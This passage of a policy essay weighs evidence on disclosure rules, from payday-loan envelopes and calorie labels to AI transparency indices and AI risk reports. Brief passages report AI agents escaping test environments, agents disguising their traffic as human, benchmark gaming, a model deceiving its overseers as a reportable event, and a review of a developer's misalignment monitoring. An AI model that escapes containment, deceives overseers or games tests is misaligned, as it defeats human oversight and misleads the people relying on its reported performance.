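4. Buyers care about it and have a real alternative.
5. Companies can detect the change in buyers' choices, and gain more from improving the product than from gaming the measure.
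6. Someone polices accuracy, closes loopholes and updates the rule as products change.

A typical privacy policy meets almost none of the conditions. When a disclosure cannot meet them, Weil and colleagues recommend other tools, such as safety standards. They prefer a ban where disclosure would leave an unacceptable hazard in place because people respond to it differently, as with mercury in food.

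Ben-Shahar and Schneider could reply that hardly any real disclosure will meet that standard. So the useful test is how much disclosure achieves when it comes close.

### Payday loans

A payday loan is a small advance that the borrower repays on the next payday, usually with a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. That works out to an annual interest rate of roughly 400%. US lenders must disclose the annual rate, but a flat fee looks cheap, and many borrowers renew the loan repeatedly.

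Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse, economists at the University of Chicago, ran an experiment in 2008 at 77 stores of a national payday lender, described in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (2009). They changed the envelope that held the borrower's cash. On some days, chosen at random, the envelope compared a typical payday rate of 443% with the rates on a credit card (16%), a car loan (18%) and a subprime mortgage (10%). On others, it showed that borrowing $300 would cost $45 in fees for two weeks and $270 for three months, against $2.50 and $15 on a credit card. Another design showed how many times people typically renew a loan before paying it off. A control group got the usual envelope.

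Over about the next four months, customers in the control group took out a loan in 54% of their pay cycles. The dollar envelope cut that share by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%. It also lowered the average amount borrowed per pay cycle by $55, from $235. The other two designs reduced the amount borrowed by less, and their effect on whether people borrowed at all was less reliable. The savings planner that Bertrand and Morse put in some of the envelopes made no difference.

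Borrowers could have worked out the dollar figures themselves by multiplying the fee by the number of renewals. But when the researchers later reached 185 participants by phone, about half said they didn't know the annual rate on a typical payday loan, and many of the others gave a number close to the fee per $100. This supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint that borrowers misunderstand annual rates. It also suggests that stating the same fact in units people already use can sometimes correct the misunderstanding.

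Customers received the envelope after signing for the loan, so it could only affect their next one, which is an odd way to meet the checklist's demand for good timing. The effect grew from 3.5 points in the first pay cycle to 6.4 points in the second, perhaps because people needed a cycle to save enough to repay. Borrowers without a college education responded more strongly than others, which is encouraging given the worry that disclosure mostly helps people who are already well informed.

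The result calls for caution, partly because only about a fifth of the customers whom the clerks asked agreed to take part. The records covered only one lender, so some customers may have borrowed elsewhere undetected. The effect was as large at five stores that had no competitor in their zip code, but those stores had only 66 participants. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on a blog about consumer credit, praises the experiment but notes that it held the lender's behavior constant. A lender that had to print these figures by law might restructure its fees or train its clerks to draw customers' attention away from the disclosure.

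Even the customers who responded best borrowed in almost half of their pay cycles. Bertrand and Morse call themselves "agnostic" on whether better disclosure is a sufficient remedy, but stress that it is cheap. The main alternative is an interest cap. By their account, a 36% cap doesn't cover a payday lender's losses from default, so it ends payday lending altogether, including for someone who knows the price and needs a car repaired to get to work. An 11% reduction in borrowing that leaves that person free to borrow is worth having, though it would disappoint anyone who thinks most of these loans are harmful.

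### Calorie labels

Calorie counts on menus come closer to meeting the checklist than almost any other disclosure. A calorie is a standard unit, the number is short, every dish can have one, and diners see it while they are choosing.

Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) pooled the evidence on calorie labels in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, written for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Across 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, labels reduced the calories people selected by 11 for a 600-calorie meal, or 1.8%, with a plausible range of 6 to 15 calories. The reviewers have high confidence in this result. They found a larger drop of 35 calories in what people ate, but have little confidence in it because most of those studies were short and took place in laboratories.

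The best-documented effect of a short, well-placed disclosure is real but small, about the number of calories in a bite of bread. The Cochrane reviewers argue that it could still matter across a whole population. That is possible, but *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) cites a modelling study that projected England's labels would reduce obesity prevalence by only 0.31% over 20 years, even assuming a reduction of 47 calories per meal, about four times Cochrane's figure.

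England has required calorie labels from food businesses with at least 250 employees since April 2022. Kalbus and colleagues tracked purchases by a panel of about 7,500 people and found no evidence that the law changed how many calories people bought. They estimated a fall of 96 calories a week, with a margin of uncertainty running from a fall of 471 to a rise of 280. People bought about 922 calories a week from large chains before the law, so the 1.8% reduction Cochrane found would be only 17 calories. The study could not have detected an effect that small, so the two results are compatible.

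In England, *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* reports that the share of adults who noticed nutrition information when eating out rose from 16.0% in 2020 to 25.8% in 2022, and the share who used it rose from 8.0% to 13.5%. Even with a number next to each dish, about three quarters of people did not report noticing it. *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy consumed*, which surveyed 6,578 customers outside 330 outlets, found no significant fall in the calories they bought. Customers still underestimated the calories in their meals after the law, but by about 61 fewer calories than before.

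Customers were therefore better informed but ordered much the same food. The label helped a little if its purpose was to let people make informed choices, but it did very little to reduce obesity by changing what diners ordered. Labels may also lead restaurants to change their recipes, which these studies did not measure.

### Los Angeles restaurant grades

For years the standard example of targeted transparency was the letter grade in Los Angeles County restaurant windows. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to give each restaurant a grade card based on its hygiene inspection, and the cards began to appear in January 1998. The same inspections had taken place for years, but customers had not seen the results.

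Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Restaurants with an A also earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas before the cards a restaurant's revenue had not responded to its hygiene score. The fall in admissions is evidence that kitchens became cleaner, since scores could also have risen if inspectors had become more lenient.

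The finding was influential. Fung, Graham and Weil used Los Angeles as a model of good disclosure, and in 2013 they cited the study as proof that simple ratings can be highly effective. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) set out to build on the result. While designing a grading trial for Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning are so rare and erratic that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect, and they wondered why the drop in Los Angeles had been so visible. Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. The new team extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added reported cases of illness.

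The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit Southern California just before the original study period. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and 1995, then fell across the region as egg producers tightened their practices and health departments warned consumers. Los Angeles introduced its grades during this decline. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

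Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model as if the other southern counties had introduced grading in 1998. None had, yet the model estimated the same "effect" for them as for Los Angeles. They also found that the model wrongly treated admissions for food poisoning and for other digestive illnesses outside Los Angeles as following the same trend, when one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, an apparent drop of about a quarter shrank to roughly zero.

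In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the decline in illness relative to the rest of California. They accept that the decline is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. This explanation seems unlikely, because illness in those counties began to fall years before any grade card went up, and it would be strange for the cards to have a larger effect in Orange County than in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

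The re-examination did not affect the findings on scores and revenue, and customers may well have preferred restaurants with an A. But without the hospital figure, whether inspectors were lenient is an open question again, and there is reason to suspect they were. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, it found grade inflation in San Diego and serious inconsistencies among inspectors in New York. (As of April 2026, the project's website still reported fewer hospital admissions in Los Angeles.) A grade on which inspectors disagree does not meet the requirement for an agreed measure, even if it is clearly displayed.

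This probably answers Bubb's question about what Los Angeles did differently from San Diego and New York. It may have done nothing differently that mattered for public health. The case for targeted transparency therefore loses its best evidence that a simple label can make people much safer, but there is still evidence that well-placed labels shift some choices. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A pop-up alert for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%. These sizeable effects came from putting an existing public score on the page where people pick a restaurant.

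### How a clear disclosure can backfire

A short, true and well-placed disclosure can also leave people worse off. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the psychology, argues that people's limited attention, their tendency to look away from unwelcome facts and their poor sense of probability can weaken or even reverse a disclosure's intended effect. A diner looking forward to a burger, for example, has a reason not to look at the calorie count beside it. The review reports that simpler, standardised and more vivid formats can help, as can showing people how they compare with others.

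The best-known case of disclosure backfiring concerns conflicts of interest, where disclosure is a nearly universal remedy. Doctors disclose payments from drug companies and financial advisers disclose commissions, on the theory that patients and clients will discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether revealing an adviser's incentive helps the person being advised. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Others advised them, and some of these advisers earned more when the guess was high.

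Disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest made their advice more biased. Advisers who knew that the other person had been warned felt freer to exaggerate, as though the warning had discharged their duty. They also exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their estimates. Listeners did, but generally not by enough. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both motives further in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

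Such disclosures may not always backfire. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experiments disagree, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms seem to reduce the harm in some of them. But they doubt the more favourable results because those experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a similar game a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

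Evidence from medicine is mixed too. Deck and Tracy cite research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of branded antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but generic prescriptions also fell, so it is unclear whether patients benefited. In states that published drug companies' payments to doctors, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more than $100 received more. Publicity may have deterred the doctors with the least at stake and left the others with little reason to hold back.

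An AI shopping agent that earns commission from sellers raises the same problem. A rule could require it to show a short notice of the commission just before the user approves a purchase. Even if the agent doesn't feel licensed to exaggerate, its provider has the same tactical reason to exaggerate as the human advisers. If users discount recommendations that carry a commission notice, a stronger sales pitch recovers the lost sales. If users can't tell how much the commission has distorted the advice, a limit on commissions would protect them better.

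### A "nutrition label" for AI

The success of food labels as an idea has made them a popular model for AI. US senators suggested a nutritional label for AI systems at hearings in 2023, and companies have since offered their own. Twilio, which sells communications software, has an AI nutrition label that describes a model, its type and several other "ingredients".

The more detailed proposal, Matt Perault's *AI Model Facts*, comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Perault offers it as an alternative to broader disclosure rules, which he argues would burden startups far more than large companies with big legal teams. The firm has a financial interest in lighter rules, so it makes sense to check what its list omits as well as what it includes. Under the proposal, each developer of a base model (a general model that other products build on) would publish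 six items.

| Item on the label | Can people compare models on it? | What might a reader do differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Date when the training data ends | Yes | Check recent events elsewhere |
| Release date | Yes | Switch to a newer model |
| Supported languages | Partly, since a list does not show how well the model handles each one | Write in a supported language or pick another model |
| Location of headquarters | Yes | Favour or avoid companies from a particular country |
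| Links to terms and policies | No, because these are long documents in different formats | Very little, judging by how people treat fine print |
| Scores on standard benchmarks | Only if developers run the same test in the same way | Choose the higher scorer for similar work |

The label is reasonably simple. Readers can understand the dates and the headquarters without an expert, and Perault would require developers to correct the label when something material changes. But in California, SB 53 already requires frontier developers to publish the release date and supported languages, so part of the label would add nothing there.

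The label does worse on placement, because a developer could meet the requirement by linking to the facts from its interface or terms of service. The European Commission does not accept a notice behind a link as a way to tell people they are talking to an AI, and the software license studies suggest why. The label would also cover only developers of base models. Someone using a bank's chatbot did not choose the model behind it and probably can't switch to another, so they lack the real alternative that the checklist requires.

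The benchmark scores are the only item likely to make developers improve their models, and they are also the easiest to game. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble the test, which raises the score more than it improves the answers. Weil and colleagues describe a similar problem in hospitals, where publishing some measures of patient safety may increase the risks that hospitals do not have to report.

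The label's biggest gap is that none of its items directly concerns harm. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would want to know how often it gives dangerous advice, and a small business might want to know how often an agent deletes the wrong files. Perault leaves out such matters partly for legal reasons. American courts generally allow the government to compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court has blocked parts of two California laws, one requiring companies to assess risks to children and the other requiring social media platforms to report how they moderate content. Perault argues that requiring developers to speculate about future safety risks would fail for the same reason.

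If that is right, the law will tend to allow mandated disclosure of the facts that matter least. But a nutrition label lists grams of fat, which a laboratory can check and which mean the same thing on every packet, rather than the food company's opinion on heart disease. There is no such standard unit for dangerous advice from AI. A developer could report how often its model failed an agreed test, which would be a factual statement about a controversial subject. Until someone creates that test, the disclosure lacks both the legal protection of a plain fact and the comparability that would make it useful.

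Short labels seem more promising for particular services than for models in general. A company's customer service chatbot could state the typical wait for a human in its opening message. Customers care about that number and can compare it across companies. An AI agent that spends its user's money could show the month's total spending each time it asks for approval, an idea borrowed from the payday envelope. Someone would still need to check the figures, and Cochrane's calorie results suggest the effects may be modest.

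A consumer label is the wrong tool for catastrophic risk. A user who picks a model with weak safeguards against bioweapons gains or loses almost nothing personally, because the danger falls mainly on other people. Weil and colleagues' advice to use standards or bans instead applies here.

Mary Graham has applied her work to AI and is more cautious than the politicians who cite food labels. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay she wrote after President Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies in July 2023, she calls even simple disclosure rules "devilishly difficult" to get right. She describes AI, with its fast-changing technology, diverse uses and uncertain risks, as "uncharted territory". She expects effective transparency to take years or decades.

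Graham's example is corporate financial reporting. The US laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise companies' reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the reporting requirement "a modest first installment". Reporting improved because investors wanted more of it, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on it, and Congress strengthened the requirements after successive crises. She wants AI regulators to plan for the same process, with constant monitoring, frequent updates and enforcement.

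The comparison offers some hope, since a disclosure rule can succeed despite a poor first version. But profit remained useful to measure throughout those decades, while an AI benchmark can lose its value within a year or two as models reach the top score. A legislature that writes particular tests into an AI label would soon require companies to publish scores that no longer distinguish their products, so it would need to let a regulator replace the tests.

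## The case that disclosure works without consumers reading it

A company may change its conduct because of a disclosure that none of its customers read if it worries that someone else might read it, such as a regulator choosing whom to inspect, a researcher comparing companies, a journalist, a fund manager or a rival's lawyer. People who take this view can accept almost every finding in the software license studies and still favour disclosure, because their case doesn't depend on consumers reading it. Hospitals reacted to the heart surgeons' report cards, though badly, even when hardly any patients used them.

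Publication could change a company in several ways, and a rule built for one of them may be useless for another. The simplest is embarrassment: managers do not want a bad number in the newspaper, and they fear consequences such as angry voters or a falling share price. Another is expert scrutiny, in which a trained reader works through the detail, finds a flaw or a falsehood and can act on it. A third is discovery, in which the company learns something about itself while compiling the report. Bennear and Olmstead, in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, group them a little differently, into market pressure, political pressure and changes inside the organisation.

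Disclosure that works by embarrassing companies needs only one number that outsiders can understand. Few outsiders need to look at it, because managers may act on the fear that they will. Disclosure aimed at experts needs far more detail and some way to check it. Companies can also learn from the tests they run in order to disclose, and this requires no readers. If that were the only benefit, lawmakers could require the tests and let companies keep the results private, which would avoid arguments about trade secrets.

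### Tap water reports

In 1996 the US Congress required community water suppliers to produce a yearly report listing the contaminants they had found and any breaches of the legal limits. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report to households. Those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and smaller ones only had to provide it on request. Researchers could therefore compare suppliers with different disclosure duties.

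In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The large suppliers had been breaking a drinking water standard about once every two years. Bennear and Olmstead estimate that requiring them to mail reports to customers cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

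Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the test to 46,900 suppliers across the country between 1990 and 2001. They paired each supplier above a cut-off with one below it that had the same type of owner and water source, the same region and a similar record, and compared how the two changed once reporting began. The duty to publish cut health violations by about 0.04 per supplier per year, a third of the average of 0.119. The drop was immediate and lasted through the four years of data. As a check, they repeated the analysis with false start dates for each year from 1994 to 1997 and found no significant effect for any of them.

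Mailing the reports had seemed important in Massachusetts, but nationally it made no reliable difference beyond that of publishing them. This is evidence against the view that the reports worked by reaching customers.

The effect may come mostly from large utilities, because the researchers could no longer find it when they left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and controlled for size more flexibly. The data also include only detected violations. Bennear had earlier found Massachusetts suppliers choosing their water samples strategically to avoid detecting violations, and checking for this nationally would have meant collecting paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers. If publication led some utilities to sample this way, part of the measured improvement was not real. Suppliers could also add more disinfectant, which kills microbes but leaves by-products that may cause cancer,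 and so replace a violation that alarms people with one that doesn't. The researchers found no rise in by-product violations, although these were rare to begin with.

Lost sales probably don't explain why the suppliers improved, because customers could hardly take their business elsewhere. The researchers estimated that even a household that drank only bottled water would buy only about 3% less from its utility. Bennear and Olmstead at first suspected political pressure. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything new from disclosure, because suppliers already had to report every violation to the state. But in the national study, the effect did not vary consistently with customers' race, income, education or politics, as it should have if voters' complaints were the cause. They now think it most likely that operators learned to run their plants better.

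The design of the rule seems to favor the earlier explanation, that suppliers feared publicity. Even the smallest suppliers had to compile a report, so if suppliers had improved because of what they learned from compiling it, the comparison would have shown little gap, unless the smallest lacked the money or staff to act on what they learned. The larger suppliers differed in that strangers could see their reports without asking. A utility manager may dread a headline about bacteria as much in a poor county as in a rich one.

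The violations were also already illegal. Publishing them made it more uncomfortable to break a limit that the government had set and could enforce, so Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as a complement to regulation. Most of the risks described in an AI developer's safety report are not subject to such limits.

### Mine safety records

Evidence from mining separates the effect of publicity from the effect of new information more cleanly, because the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration was already posting the facts on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, included a section on mine safety. The securities regulator's rule to carry it out, the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), requires mine operators that file reports for investors to include their safety violations, citations and deaths in those reports. They must also make a separate filing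 when they receive certain serious orders, such as one for imminent danger.

Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to file with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the filings led to about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, writes that they studied 151 owners registered with the SEC and counted citations per hour of inspection, so a mine could not look safer just by getting fewer visits. Mine operators report injuries themselves, but government inspectors write the citations. Since both fell, it is less likely that companies were merely hiding accidents.

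Investors reacted to the filings although they could have read the same facts elsewhere. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the mine agency's website. The median share price reaction to a safety report was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Funds that specialise in socially responsible investing reacted particularly strongly. The improvement came with a 0.9% fall in productivity relative to mines outside the rule, which suggests that the mines did more than rewrite their paperwork.

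This is the best evidence that a disclosure can change conduct through readers who are not customers. It does not quite rule out the possibility that the disclosure worked by informing the executives themselves, because those who sign an annual report may never have looked at the mine agency's website either. For AI, a safety document on a developer's own website may therefore do less than the same facts published where fund managers already check every day.

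### Factory emissions

The most celebrated American disclosure law has weaker evidence behind it. A 1986 law requires factories and other industrial sites to report the toxic chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory doesn't offer full picture of pollution*, almost 21,000 sites reported on 650 chemicals in 2010, and releases were 30% lower than in 2001.

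A fall of 30% looks better than any result in the water or mine studies, but unlike those studies, a national total has no comparison group. The decade ended in a deep recession, which would have cut emissions with or without a register. The plants also report their own emissions, and the EPA warned that the figures are often estimates. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with the EPA's air monitor readings and found that the large drops companies reported did not always appear there.

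Other work is more favorable to the inventory. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) used a test based on first digits. In many large sets of real-world figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, so invented figures can often be detected. By this test, reports on lead seem to have become more accurate. Errors can also overstate emissions. ProPublica reporters once found figures in the inventory that pointed to flagrant misconduct and dangerous emissions. The figures were public on the EPA's website, yet they had led to no public outcry or enforcement. The reporters then discovered that the figures were false. The people who were supposed to be reading them had either not looked or not checked what they saw.

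An AI system card is more like a factory's emissions report than a mine's citations, because the developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. If the rate of dangerous answers falls from one card to the next, the model may be safer or the test may be easier.

### Who reads AI disclosures now

AI disclosures do have expert readers. Academics have graded developers on their openness since 2023 without any legal power, so the results are a useful test of whether embarrassment alone can make companies disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model once people are using it. The average score in the first edition, in 2023, was 37. For the 2024 edition the team asked companies to send in reports, and the average rose to 58. On average,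 each company made new information public on 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal processes to prepare their answers.

The average score fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised the indicators and made several stricter, and four of the 13 companies it scored were not in the 2024 comparison. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29, which seems too much for stricter scoring to explain.

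Five of the biggest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, embarrassment can push companies to raise very low scores but not to improve much beyond that, and its effect may fade once the ranking is no longer news.

The companies also disclose the least about what experts most need to know. They generally publish the results of safety and ability tests, but often don't describe the method in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, and a reader who doesn't know whether the answers were in that data can't learn much from a model's score.

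The gaps are wider for AI agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each, including guardrails, outside testing, known incidents and sandboxing (confining the agent to a closed-off part of a computer), and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The missing share was 66% for enterprise agents, which companies use to automate office work, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Only four agents had their own published system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

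Most other developers build on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The maker's system card covers that model but gives little information about what happens after another company connects it to a customer's email and payment details. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), the lead researcher, Leon Staufer, argues that critical behavior comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as from the underlying model. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Only the four with their own system cards have any published safety evaluation of the agent.

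An empty entry does not prove that a developer skipped the test, because Staufer and colleagues recorded only public information and ran no tests of their own. They wrote to every company and allowed four weeks for corrections. Developers of 23% of the agents replied, and only four offered substantive comments. The prospect of a blank row in an academic table was evidently not enough to make most of these companies respond.

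California's SB 53 does little about this gap. It covers companies that train frontier models, so a business that builds a browser agent on someone else's model usually won't have to publish a transparency report. Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies more widely, but it concerns whether people know they are dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of identifying themselves by default, and six used browser signatures that made their traffic look like a person's. The index predates the start of the European duty in August 2026, so repeating the count would be a good early measure of whether the duty is working.

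### What an expert found in a risk report

The clearest case of expert scrutiny in AI is a review published in October 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covered part of a risk report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

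METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful journalist or professor working from the published report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. Some of what a developer withholds may be dangerous to publish, so instead of requiring full publication, a law could give an independent reviewer the full version and let the reviewer publish a verdict. SB 53 does not require this, so a developer can comply without giving any outside reviewer the kind of access METR had.

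A critical review is evidence that a capable reader exists, but not yet that the company behaves differently as a result, which is what the water and mine studies measured. SB 53 is too new for a study of that kind, and researchers cannot see the incident reports that developers file under it. Even with more years of data, they would struggle to find a comparison group, because the law covers every large developer within its reach and small developers are too different.

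Regulators also read what companies publish. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to investigate two leading developers, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had got out of their test environments. This is a strong example for supporters of disclosure, but it also gives other companies a good reason to keep quiet about embarrassing incidents unless the law requires them to report.

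### Investors as readers

The mine study suggests that AI disclosures might do more in financial filings. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) propose that listed companies use their annual reports to discuss how they manage AI risks, and promptly file a notice after a serious AI incident, as they already must after a serious cyberattack. They also want large private companies to meet the same standards, complaining that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed less than their listed rivals. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it now has public shareholders who can sell if they dislike what they read.

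Strauss and O'Reilly would require companies to disclose what is material, meaning what an investor would care about because it affects the business. They deliberately leave stories of runaway superintelligence out of corporate filings. That keeps the filings sober, but a serious harm to strangers might cost a company very little and so never count as material. The mine rule avoided this problem because Congress listed the violations and deaths that companies had to report, instead of letting them judge which ones mattered to investors. A similar AI rule could list events such as an agent leaving its test environment or a model deceiving the people who oversee it.

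Financial disclosure also has advantages that would be hard to copy for AI. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that shareholders can bring expensive lawsuits over false statements, that professional analysts turn dense filings into prices ordinary people can understand, and that an unhappy investor can move to another company at once. Someone whose landlord or employer uses an AI system has none of these advantages. When AI harms people in that position, disclosures are more likely to be useful to regulators and researchers.

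### Which failures better enforcement would cure

Laws that rely on expert readers still fail, sometimes for reasons that stricter enforcement would not directly address. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three fallacies in rules that make developers describe their training data. Lawmakers ask for facts that do not serve their stated goal (the specification gap), do too little to make companies comply and tell the truth (the enforcement gap), and assume that accurate information will change what developers do (the impact gap).

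California's AB 2013 is an example of the specification gap. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. Even if a company complies fully, a novelist who reads that its data contains copyrighted material still can't tell whether her book was used. She would need a way to ask about a particular text, and Shen and colleagues find no current law that gives her one.

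California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. It would probably be enforced through the state's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Breaches of the EU's transparency rules carry penalties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer might rationally prefer to say nothing, because an honest summary of its training data could help somebody sue it for copyright infringement. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A named enforcer and a penalty on that scale would probably make developers more willing to disclose.

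New York City's Local Law 144 shows that even a clear duty can produce very little disclosure. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators looked for the audits at 391 employers and found 18.

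A low number of posted audits does not show how many employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in an employment decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt, or uses no such tool. More inspectors would help somewhat, but it would be better to require every employer with a screening tool to post either an audit or a statement of why it thought none was necessary. An employer that used a tool and posted nothing would then be breaking the law, and researchers could do much of the inspectors' work by checking websites.

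Government agencies have also used narrow definitions to avoid disclosure. Guha and colleagues describe a 2020 presidential order that told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. At most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection refused to count its facial scanning as AI. An earlier attempt to compile such a list took about 30 Stanford students more than a year. The inventories could mislead people without anyone lying, because each agency decided what counted as AI.

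Checking whether a published statement is true requires money and a reliable way to measure, as well as willing inspectors. Food labels are the usual model for AI disclosure, but regulators have a poor record of verifying them. Shen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A bigger budget could fix this, since any competent laboratory can measure vitamin C.

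Much of what AI developers disclose has no equivalent laboratory test. Nobody can tell from a finished model whether its maker licensed the data or fairly paid the people who labelled it, so a regulator would need access to the company's files or a tip from an employee. Guha and colleagues point out that a developer can report how its model scored on a named test but may be unable to predict every harm the model could do, so a rule that demands a prediction will get guesswork. METR objects that, for the risks it examined, the tests themselves might miss a serious problem. That objection would still apply if an enforcement agency made Anthropic run its tests honestly and publish every result.

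In many cases, the impact gap would also remain even with good enforcement. If every capable writing model has trained on copyrighted books, a customer who objects has no alternative. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. Shen and colleagues cite the rule that made US food companies declare sesame as an allergen. More products listed sesame afterward, since a company risks less by declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly respond to a strict training-data rule by listing thousands of sources in no useful order.

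The accounting research that Guha and colleagues cite suggests when enforcement matters most. When countries adopted new international reporting standards, the benefits were concentrated where regulators had also stepped up enforcement. Yet disclosure rules for hedge funds brought benefits without regulatory enforcement, apparently because the funds' investors were sophisticated, and the rules led funds to change how they governed themselves. A developer with a few large corporate clients who know what to ask for may therefore need less policing than one whose users are mostly teenagers.

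Enforcement can also discourage candour if it penalises reporting. A developer that expects an investigation whenever it reports that an agent has escaped its control has a reason to define such events narrowly, or to stop looking for them. Regulators can weaken that incentive by treating concealment much more harshly than a promptly reported accident. Guha and colleagues suggest a reporting system for AI modelled on the one for drug side effects, which collects reports of harm so that researchers can find patterns. Such a system needs many reports, including routine ones, and companies will not send those to an office they know mainly for its fines.

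## The case that AI readers make disclosure useful

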